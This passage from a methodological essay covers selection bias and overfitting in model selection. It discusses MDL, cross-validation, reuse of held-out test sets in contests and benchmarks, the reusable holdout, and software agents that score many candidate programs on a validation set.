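Quinlan and Rivest illustrate minimum description length with a table of 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some activity and five not, described by four weather variables. A tree with five leaves classifies all 14 correctly. It takes 18.2 bits to describe, plus 5.6 to state that there are no exceptions, for a total of 23.8. A tree that splits only on humidity totals 18.9 bits. A single leaf that always predicts "suitable" totals 16.0, although it classifies only 64% of the mornings correctly. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that no split is worth the bits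 needed to describe it, and that the best prediction for a new morning is always "suitable".

They then compared MDL with C4, a leading tree-building program, on six datasets. They built the trees on two thirds of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The last column of the table shows the results of counting the bits for the exceptions twice, which allows larger trees.

| Dataset | Test error: C4 | Test error: MDL | Test error: MDL, exceptions counted twice |
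|---|---|---|---|
| Hypo | 0.55% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Discordant | 1.25% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| LED | 28.1% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| Credit | 16.1% | 17.4% | 13.5% |
| Endgame | 13.6% | 17.9% | 11.5% |
| Prob-Disj | 14.9% | 20.5% | 13.5% |

Quinlan and Rivest found these results encouraging, but standard MDL had a higher error than C4 on five of the six datasets. They think its trees for the last two were probably too small. Doubling the weight on the exceptions helped a lot on those two, though they admit they have little theory to support it. That weight is a hyperparameter, so doubling it because of this table is tuning on the test set.

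In *Learning Classification Trees*, Buntine (1991) compared a similar minimum-encoding method and two standard tree builders with a Bayesian method that averages over many trees. Averaging was consistently as good as the other methods or better, which agrees with the earlier results for averaged regressions.

### Three methods on one noisy problem

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, tested MDL on an artificial problem where they could calculate every model's true error exactly. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into 100 equal segments with alternating labels, drew random points from it, and flipped each point's label with probability 20%. A candidate model cuts the line at *d* places and switches its prediction at each cut. For each *d*, their program found the model with the fewest training errors. The selection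 method then only had to choose *d*, and the right answer was about 100.

They compared three ways of choosing it from *m* examples, writing *e* for the training error at a given *d*:

- MDL minimises H(*e*) + H(*d*/*m*), where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is approximately the number of bits per example needed to say where the errors and the switches are.
- A penalty adapted from Vladimir Vapnik's theory of learning minimises *e* + (*d*/*m*)(1 + √(1 + *em*/*d*)). Kearns and colleagues dropped a logarithmic factor from the original because it made the method uncompetitive.
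- Hold-out validation fits the models on 90% of the examples and chooses the *d* with the lowest error on the other 10%.

They ran all three on samples of up to 3,000 examples and averaged the results over ten trials at each size.

| Training examples | Vapnik's penalty | MDL | Hold-out validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 | Underfits, highest error | Fits all the noise, lowest error | In between |
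| About 1,000 to 2,500 | Settles at 100 switches, lowest error | Still fits all the noise, highest error | In between |
| Above about 2,500 | About 100 switches | Drops to 100 switches, error about the same as Vapnik's penalty | Close to 100 switches, slightly higher error |

With 500 examples, Vapnik's penalty selected a model with about 40 switches, and MDL selected one with about 200. The MDL model overfitted badly but still predicted better, because it included most of the real segments along with the noise. From about 1,000 examples onward, MDL's true error stayed near 20%, the share of flipped labels, until MDL suddenly stopped fitting the noise.

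The code lengths explain this. In a sample of 2,000, a model that reproduces every label needs about 676 switches by Kearns and colleagues' formula, which take about 1,846 bits to describe. The correct 100 switches, plus a list of the 400 or so flipped labels, take about 2,017 bits. The overfitted description is shorter because neighbouring points have the same label about two thirds of the time, so recording only where the labels change is efficient. But the overfitted model predicts new labels less well than the correct one. With 4,000 examples, the correct model gives the shorter description, at about 3,562 bits against 3,656 for the overfitted model.

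More noise made this much worse. When Kearns and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, MDL was still overfitting with 15,000 examples. Adjusting the penalties didn't solve the problem. Halving Vapnik's penalty reduced underfitting on small samples but caused overfitting across a wide range of larger ones, and strengthening MDL's penalty made it underfit.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that no formula based only on training error and complexity relative to sample size can work well on every problem. For any such formula, they constructed two problems and showed that it must do badly on at least one, while hold-out validation can succeed on both. In the first, the true label is always the same and only noise varies, so the simplest model is best even though every added switch lowers the training error. In the second, the label depends on whether an even or odd number of *m*/2 features are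 "yes". The simpler models available for this problem do no better than guessing, so training error barely improves until the model is complex enough to be exactly right. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that the second problem is unlike most real ones.

Hold-out validation also came with a guarantee that its error on *m* examples is at most the error of any other method trained on the smaller fitting part, plus a term that shrinks as the held-out part grows. With only two of 20 examples held out, the guarantee is useless.

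Kearns and colleagues had warned that other codes might do better than theirs, and supporters of message-length methods later blamed the code. *Finding Cutpoints in Noisy Binary Sequences* (Viswanathan, Wallace and colleagues, 1999) identified an inefficiency in Kearns and colleagues' version of MDL and tested a revised version along with an MML method. *An Optimal Approach to Mining Boolean Functions from Noisy Data* (Viswanathan and Wallace, 2003) reported that MML did better on this problem than Vapnik's penalty, MDL and hold-out validation.

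That seems a fair defence of the principle, but it weakens the practical case for MDL. A researcher with one small dataset cannot discover that her code is inefficient. A good code is also easier to design after an earlier one has failed on the same problem, so success on a new problem would have been stronger evidence.

### Is a preference for simplicity justified?

Cullen Schaffer argued in 1993 that avoiding overfitting is itself a bias, which helps on some problems and hurts on others. To see this in the worked example, suppose the starting rule has again scored 14, but one of the hundred rivals is now right 85% of the time. The table gives the expected true accuracy of the chosen rule.

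| Rivals | Choose the highest training accuracy | Choose the shortest description |
|---|---|---|
| 100 coin-flip rules | 52% | 70% |
| 99 coin-flip rules and one that is right 85% of the time | 78% | 76% |

With a very good rival on the list, MDL does slightly worse, because that rival gets the necessary 18 correct only about 40% of the time. Kearns and colleagues provide a clearer case with their small samples, where the method that overfitted had the lowest error. They also cite later work by Schaffer and by David Wolpert that essentially proves no learning method does well on every problem.

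I find it convincing, up to a point, to reply that those proofs treat all conceivable problems alike, including ones with no pattern to find, while researchers usually have some idea of what kind of problem they are studying.

The code also makes the assumption explicit. Giving the starting rule a one-bit name treats it as equally plausible as all hundred rivals combined. If the researcher had good reason to expect more from one rival, she could have given it a short name too, but only before seeing the labels.

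Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober gave a different defence of simplicity in 1994, arguing that simpler models often predict better, whether or not the world is simple. They relied on Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which estimates predictive performance by subtracting the number of adjustable parameters from the logarithm of the best-fitting model's likelihood. This penalty is 1.44 bits per parameter at any sample size, while the approximate MDL penalty is 2.2 bits per parameter with 20 examples and 5.0 with 1,000.

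AIC does not protect against overfitting in the worked example, because all 101 rules have the same number of adjustable parameters. It penalizes them equally and selects the one with the best fit. Forster and Sober's argument supports penalizing flexibility within a model, but staged selection also needs a penalty for the number of models tried.

In *Bayes not Bust!*, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy give a Bayesian reply to Forster and Sober. They argue that AIC is inadequate for many statistical problems on which MML performs well, and that message length is a better definition of simplicity. Dowe (2010) distinguishes inference, which looks for the best explanation of the data, from prediction. Grünwald and Roos take the more pragmatic view that someone can give a simple model a short name without believing it is true, merely hoping that a few variables will predict reasonably well until more data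 arrive.

### MDL and cross-validation

MDL can also be seen as a method of prediction. Suppose a model predicts each example from those before it and is scored by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The sum of these scores equals the length, in bits, of a description of the data. Grünwald and Roos therefore describe MDL as similar in spirit to leave-one-out cross-validation, except that MDL predicts each example only from earlier ones, while leave-one-out uses all the others.

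Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, give an example of how much this can matter. One model is a general law that every case has a certain property. The other allows any proportion of cases to have it, with all proportions equally likely at the start. Every case observed so far fits the law, so the law needs no bits to encode the data. The table shows how many bits the flexible model needs.

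| Cases observed | Predicting forwards | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

When the flexible model predicts each case from the earlier ones, it gives the property a probability of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, and those poor early predictions count towards its total score. Leave-one-out never makes the model predict from so little data. As cases accumulate, the weight that leave-one-out gives to the law levels off at about 73%. Gronau and Wagenmakers regard this as a serious defect.

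Whether it is one depends on the question. After 1,000 cases, the flexible model gives the next one a probability of 99.9%, so the choice of model hardly matters for prediction, though it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know whether the law is true. In a 2019 commentary on Gronau and Wagenmakers' paper, Danielle Navarro goes further and doubts that any selection score can settle a scientific question. Her doubt applies less to the clinic, which only wants to know which rule will be right most often. But no score computed from the clinic's forty records can show whether future patients will resemble the patients in those records.

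Cross-validation requires held-out examples that are representative of new ones and numerous enough to limit noise, but it works with any measure of performance, including accuracy. MDL requires a sensible code, written in advance, and measures performance in bits. Grünwald and Roos note that MDL can do badly without modification when every model under consideration is wrong.

MDL and cross-validation tend to agree when there are plenty of examples and one candidate is clearly better, as all three methods did on Kearns and colleagues' larger samples. They differ most when there are many candidates and few examples. Cross-validation doesn't protect against the coin-flip rules, because they have nothing to fit, but MDL usually rejects them because it also counts the bits needed to name a rule.

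MDL gives no estimate of the selected model's accuracy, so the researcher still needs fresh examples for that.

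## Contests and public benchmarks: many models scored on one held-out set

In a prediction contest, the organisers hold back the test examples so entrants can't train on them. But a contest may score hundreds of entries on the same examples, and researchers may compare models on a public benchmark for years. If people see the scores and adjust their models, the held-out set gradually becomes a validation set.

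### The 2006 performance prediction challenge

Isabelle Guyon and colleagues ran a contest from September 2005 to 1 March 2006 to test how well people can judge their own models. Lucas (2005) circulated the call for entries, *IJCNN 2006 Model Selection + Performance Prediction Competition*. Entrants had to classify the test examples in five two-class datasets and predict their own error on each. During the contest, they could also submit results on a separate validation set, whose labels the organisers planned to release a month before the deadline.

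*Prediction Competitions*, a blog post from the time, explains that an entry's score was its error plus the gap between its predicted and actual error, with lower scores better. Someone with an error of 12% who had predicted 8% would score 16%, behind someone with an error of 14% who had predicted it exactly. Each test set had at least 17,000 examples, which gives a standard error of about a quarter of a point at an error of 12%. Chance variation in the test set therefore can't explain a prediction that was several points too low.

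More than 100 people took part in the 180-day contest. Avula, Veesam and colleagues (2022) summarise its results second-hand in *Building Robust Machine Learning Models for Small Chemical Science Data*. Most entrants predicted a lower error than they got. The models truly improved only in the first 45 days, then began to overfit.

The overconfidence is good evidence of selection bias because the test sets were so large. The 45-day figure is harder to interpret because every dataset has a lowest achievable error, so progress would have slowed eventually even without overfitting.

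The organisers' later account is more favourable to cross-validation. In their 2010 editorial, Guyon and colleagues say that cross-validation scores may predict a model's performance poorly but are decent for choosing between models, provided every model is scored on the same splits. Lutz shared first place with Gavin Cawley, whose later work with Talbot appears above. Lutz combined many shallow decision trees and used cross-validation to set their number and the strength of regularisation. According to *Leave one out cross validation based model selection criteria*, Cawley estimated his error with an outer layer of cross-validation and repeated the model selection in every fold. Guyon and colleagues also mention an entrant in their contests who searched very widely and still did well, using regularisation and early stopping to limit overfitting.

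Contests can also introduce selection bias when they pick the winner. The Fragile Families Challenge asked dozens of teams to predict life outcomes from survey data, then used the same held-out data to choose the winners and for the final evaluation. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports that the cross-validated scores of its own automated models on five outcomes were similar to the winning scores but slightly lower. Selection may have raised the winners' scores, but the winners also trained on more data (2,121 cases, compared with 80% of that number in each fold for the automated models), and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

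### Rebuilt test sets and Kaggle contests

By 2019, researchers had spent most of a decade comparing image classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each benchmark by following the original collection procedures, then scored a wide range of existing models on the old and new images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

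Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, cites the ImageNet drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder. If reuse had caused the drop, gains on the old images should have shrunk on the new ones, because the latest models were developed after the most reuse of the old test set. But each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

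Reuse is also an unlikely explanation because the ImageNet test set is large. For a million models fixed in advance and tested on its 50,000 images, the union bound gives a margin of error of only about 1.3 points.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained much of the ImageNet drop. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones by how often people agreed that an image showed its label. Only a few people judged each image, so these agreement rates were noisy. The new candidate images were harder on average, and many that matched an old image did so partly by chance. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Much of the drop therefore came from using noisy scores to select images, not models.

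Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, usually divides the held-out examples into a public part, which supplies the scores entrants see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In most of the classification contests, the public and private scores differed about as much as they would have if nobody had adapted to the public examples. The exceptions usually had small test sets or non-random splits.

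These studies cover contests and image classifiers from before 2020. They don't show what happens when a model has seen the test examples in training, which is a different problem from reusing a test set. For a researcher with only a few dozen examples, the Kaggle exceptions matter more than the average, because those contests had small test sets and the researcher's will be small too.

### Why reuse often does little harm

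The simplest explanation is that the test sets were large, which left little noise to select on. Similar models also share most of that noise, as Mania and colleagues showed for ImageNet classifiers. A third likely reason is limited feedback. Contest entrants typically see one score per submission and can submit only a few times a day, and most use the score to check ideas they already had.

Someone who deliberately exploits the feedback can inflate a public score far more. Suppose a contest has 4,000 public examples in two balanced classes, and an entrant submits 400 sets of random guesses. She reverses every guess in the sets that score below 50%, which brings the average score of the 400 sets to about 51%. Then she submits their majority vote, which scores about 60% on the public examples. The best single set would score about 52%. On new examples, both methods are right half the time.

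Organisers can make it harder to overfit the held-out set by revealing less about scores on it. The Ladder scheme updates an entrant's score only when a new submission beats their previous best by some margin. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds random noise to this scheme and proves a limit on how far the reported best score can differ from the true one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is 1/*n*^0.4, where *n* is the number of held-out examples. This is about 2.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples and 30 points for 20 examples.

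*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) examines how many submissions an organiser can allow before entrants start to fit the public examples. It tests several schemes against a simulated entrant who uses the scores to screen variables, much as in Freedman's experiment. Some of the schemes resample the held-out data to judge whether a new submission is really better than the old one. The required odds that it is better range from even in the loosest setting to 99 to 1 in the strictest.

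### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *The Reusable Holdout*, proposed a more general method, for any analyst who wants to keep asking questions of the same held-out data. It works like this:

1. Split the data into a training part, which the analyst can see, and a holdout, which only a program can see. Set a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget of warnings.
2. The analyst proposes a model, and the program computes its accuracy on both parts.
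3. If the two accuracies differ by less than the threshold, with some random noise added, the program reports the training accuracy. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the program reports the holdout accuracy with a little noise added and deducts one warning from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise keeps any single holdout example from having much influence on any answer, a property called differential privacy. An analyst who can learn very little about individual examples can't fit a model to them. The holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly the square root of the number of warnings.

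Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 variables unrelated to the labels. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that were associated with the labels in the same direction in both sets. The resulting classifier appeared more than 60% accurate with an ordinary holdout, but its reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50% with the reusable one.

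The method is of little use to the clinic. With 20 patients in the holdout, each one changes the accuracy by 5 points, so hiding any one patient's influence would take noise of well over 5 points. Chance differences also make it hard to set a threshold. With 20 patients in each half of the data, an unfitted rule with a true accuracy of 50% would still have scores at least 5 points apart on the two halves about 87% of the time. A 4-point threshold would use up the warnings almost immediately, and a much higher one would miss most overfitting. Each half would need about 1,250 patients for 4 points to equal two standard deviations of the chance difference between them.

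### Picking the best of *k* on 2,047 datasets

Roth measured the effect of ignoring these precautions on 2,047 two-class datasets with a median of 1,901 examples. In the main experiment, Roth prepared 19 configurations (nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees), drew *k* of them at random, and kept the one with the best AUC on the test set. Roth compared this with a clean workflow that picked one configuration at random and scored it by cross-validation. The third column of the table shows each result minus the result for *k* = 1.

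| Configurations tried (*k*) | Best test AUC minus clean AUC | Rise since *k* = 1 | Datasets with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | – | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 0.019 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 0.043 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 0.061 | 92% |
| 15 | +0.043 | 0.064 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 0.065 | 92% |

With one configuration there is nothing to select, so the difference should average zero. Roth attributes the negative figure to noise in a single test score, or to chance. Neither explanation seems adequate, because noise makes scores more variable without lowering their average, and with 2,047 datasets the figure is about 25 standard errors below zero. The two workflows probably differ in some other way that favours the clean one. Roth notes that even a clean cross-validation score can include some selection.

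Whatever the cause, a constant handicap of about 0.02 would explain the first two rows. The best of two configurations gains about 0.02 over a single one, which roughly cancels the handicap. The third column also closely follows the best-of-*K* pattern from the coin-flip example. Independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.037 would reproduce each of its figures to within about 0.004. So Roth's near-zero result shouldn't reassure a researcher who tries only two configurations.

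Roth's related experiment on screening learning algorithms has a similar problem. The inflation was 0.013 with one, five or eleven algorithms. Since it was present with only one, it can't come from choosing among several. Roth nevertheless calls it selection bias and explains that the algorithms' errors are highly correlated.

### The choice of baseline

The inflation in the main experiment hardly depended on dataset size (its correlation with the logarithm of sample size was −0.04). This appears to contradict both the ImageNet result and the formulas in which selection bias shrinks as *n* grows.

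Most of the contradiction comes from the use of different baselines. Suppose half the candidates have a true accuracy of 80%, half have 70%, and the test set is large enough to eliminate noise. The best test score is 80% and a random pick averages 75%, so Roth's measure would show an inflation of 5 points, even though the selection bias is zero because the winner's true accuracy is 80%. Recht and colleagues compared each model with itself on new images, so real differences between models could not add to the drop they measured.

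Roth recognises this and tries to separate luck from real differences with a second experiment, which reports the best result from ten random seeds. The ten models differ only in their seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, so Roth assumes they are equally good and the whole gain from picking the best is luck.

| Examples | Gain from picking the best configuration | Gain from picking the best seed | Estimated share due to luck |
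|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 88% |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 8% |

On the largest datasets, nearly all of the gain reflects real differences between learning methods, which is why it didn't shrink. This fits Recht and colleagues' explanation of the ImageNet drop better than it fits Roth's.

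The shares for smaller datasets are less certain. The gain from seeds fell by a factor of eight between 2,000 and 5,000 examples, whereas noise proportional to 1/√*n* would have fallen by a factor of only 1.6. The two rows also use different collections of datasets (239 and 151), which may explain part of the drop. In another of Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten seeds gained only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression. The general pattern is still plausible, and in small samples most of the apparent gain from choosing by test score is probably luck.

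Roth also found that preparing the variables on all the data without using the labels, for example by rescaling them, changed the AUC by less than 0.01. Choosing variables on all the data added only 0.001 to the AUC on 72 datasets with fewer variables than examples. It added 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one variable for every ten examples, and up to 0.10 on some of them, which fits Ambroise and McLachlan's findings on gene data. The usual 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation fell well short of 95% coverage at every dataset size, and contained the AUC measured on a separate half of the data only about 55% of the time. Using the standard deviation across folds without dividing it by √5 raised this to about 87%.

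Choosing the performance measure is another opportunity for selection. On 100 datasets, switching among six standard measures changed whether logistic regression or a random forest scored higher in 31% of cases. *How to Judge a Competition* finds that a contest's final ranking is usually very sensitive to the measure, so organisers need to choose the measure before they see any entries.

### Software agents that try many models

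A software agent can now do all of staged selection by itself. It writes a program to train a model, scores the model on held-out examples, revises the program and repeats, usually building on the best-scoring version. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests and counts how often they would have won a medal.

Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, used a smaller version of the benchmark to measure how the final choice of program affects the medal rate. Their agents built a set of candidate programs and submitted the one with the best validation score. Submitting the one with the best test score instead would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. The best agent's actual medal rate was about 48%.

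That gap is an upper limit on what a better selection method could recover. Even choosing by true accuracy would not match choosing by test score, because the program with the best test score is partly lucky. The gap can also be large without any overtuning, since the measure of overtuning includes only programs that led on validation score at some point. The medal rates come from 2025 agents. Stronger agents may write better programs, but trying more programs against the same small validation set makes it more likely that one will score well by luck.

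### Perfect training scores and double descent

Many of the models that agents and contest entrants train are large enough to fit every training example exactly, but this does not by itself make them predict badly. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) used the term "double descent" for a pattern in which test error rises as a model approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data, then falls again as the model grows further. A version of Freedman's regression shows this second fall. Suppose there are 100 training examples and the variables are independent, normally distributed noise. When many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, the procedure picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. Compared with always predicting the true mean, the average squared error on new data is about 100% higher with 50 variables, 1,000% higher with 90, 101% higher with 200 and 11% higher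 with 1,000. The regressions with 200 and 1,000 variables both fit all 100 training examples perfectly, but with 1,000 there are many more perfect fits to choose from, and the one with the smallest weights makes predictions that stay close to the mean.
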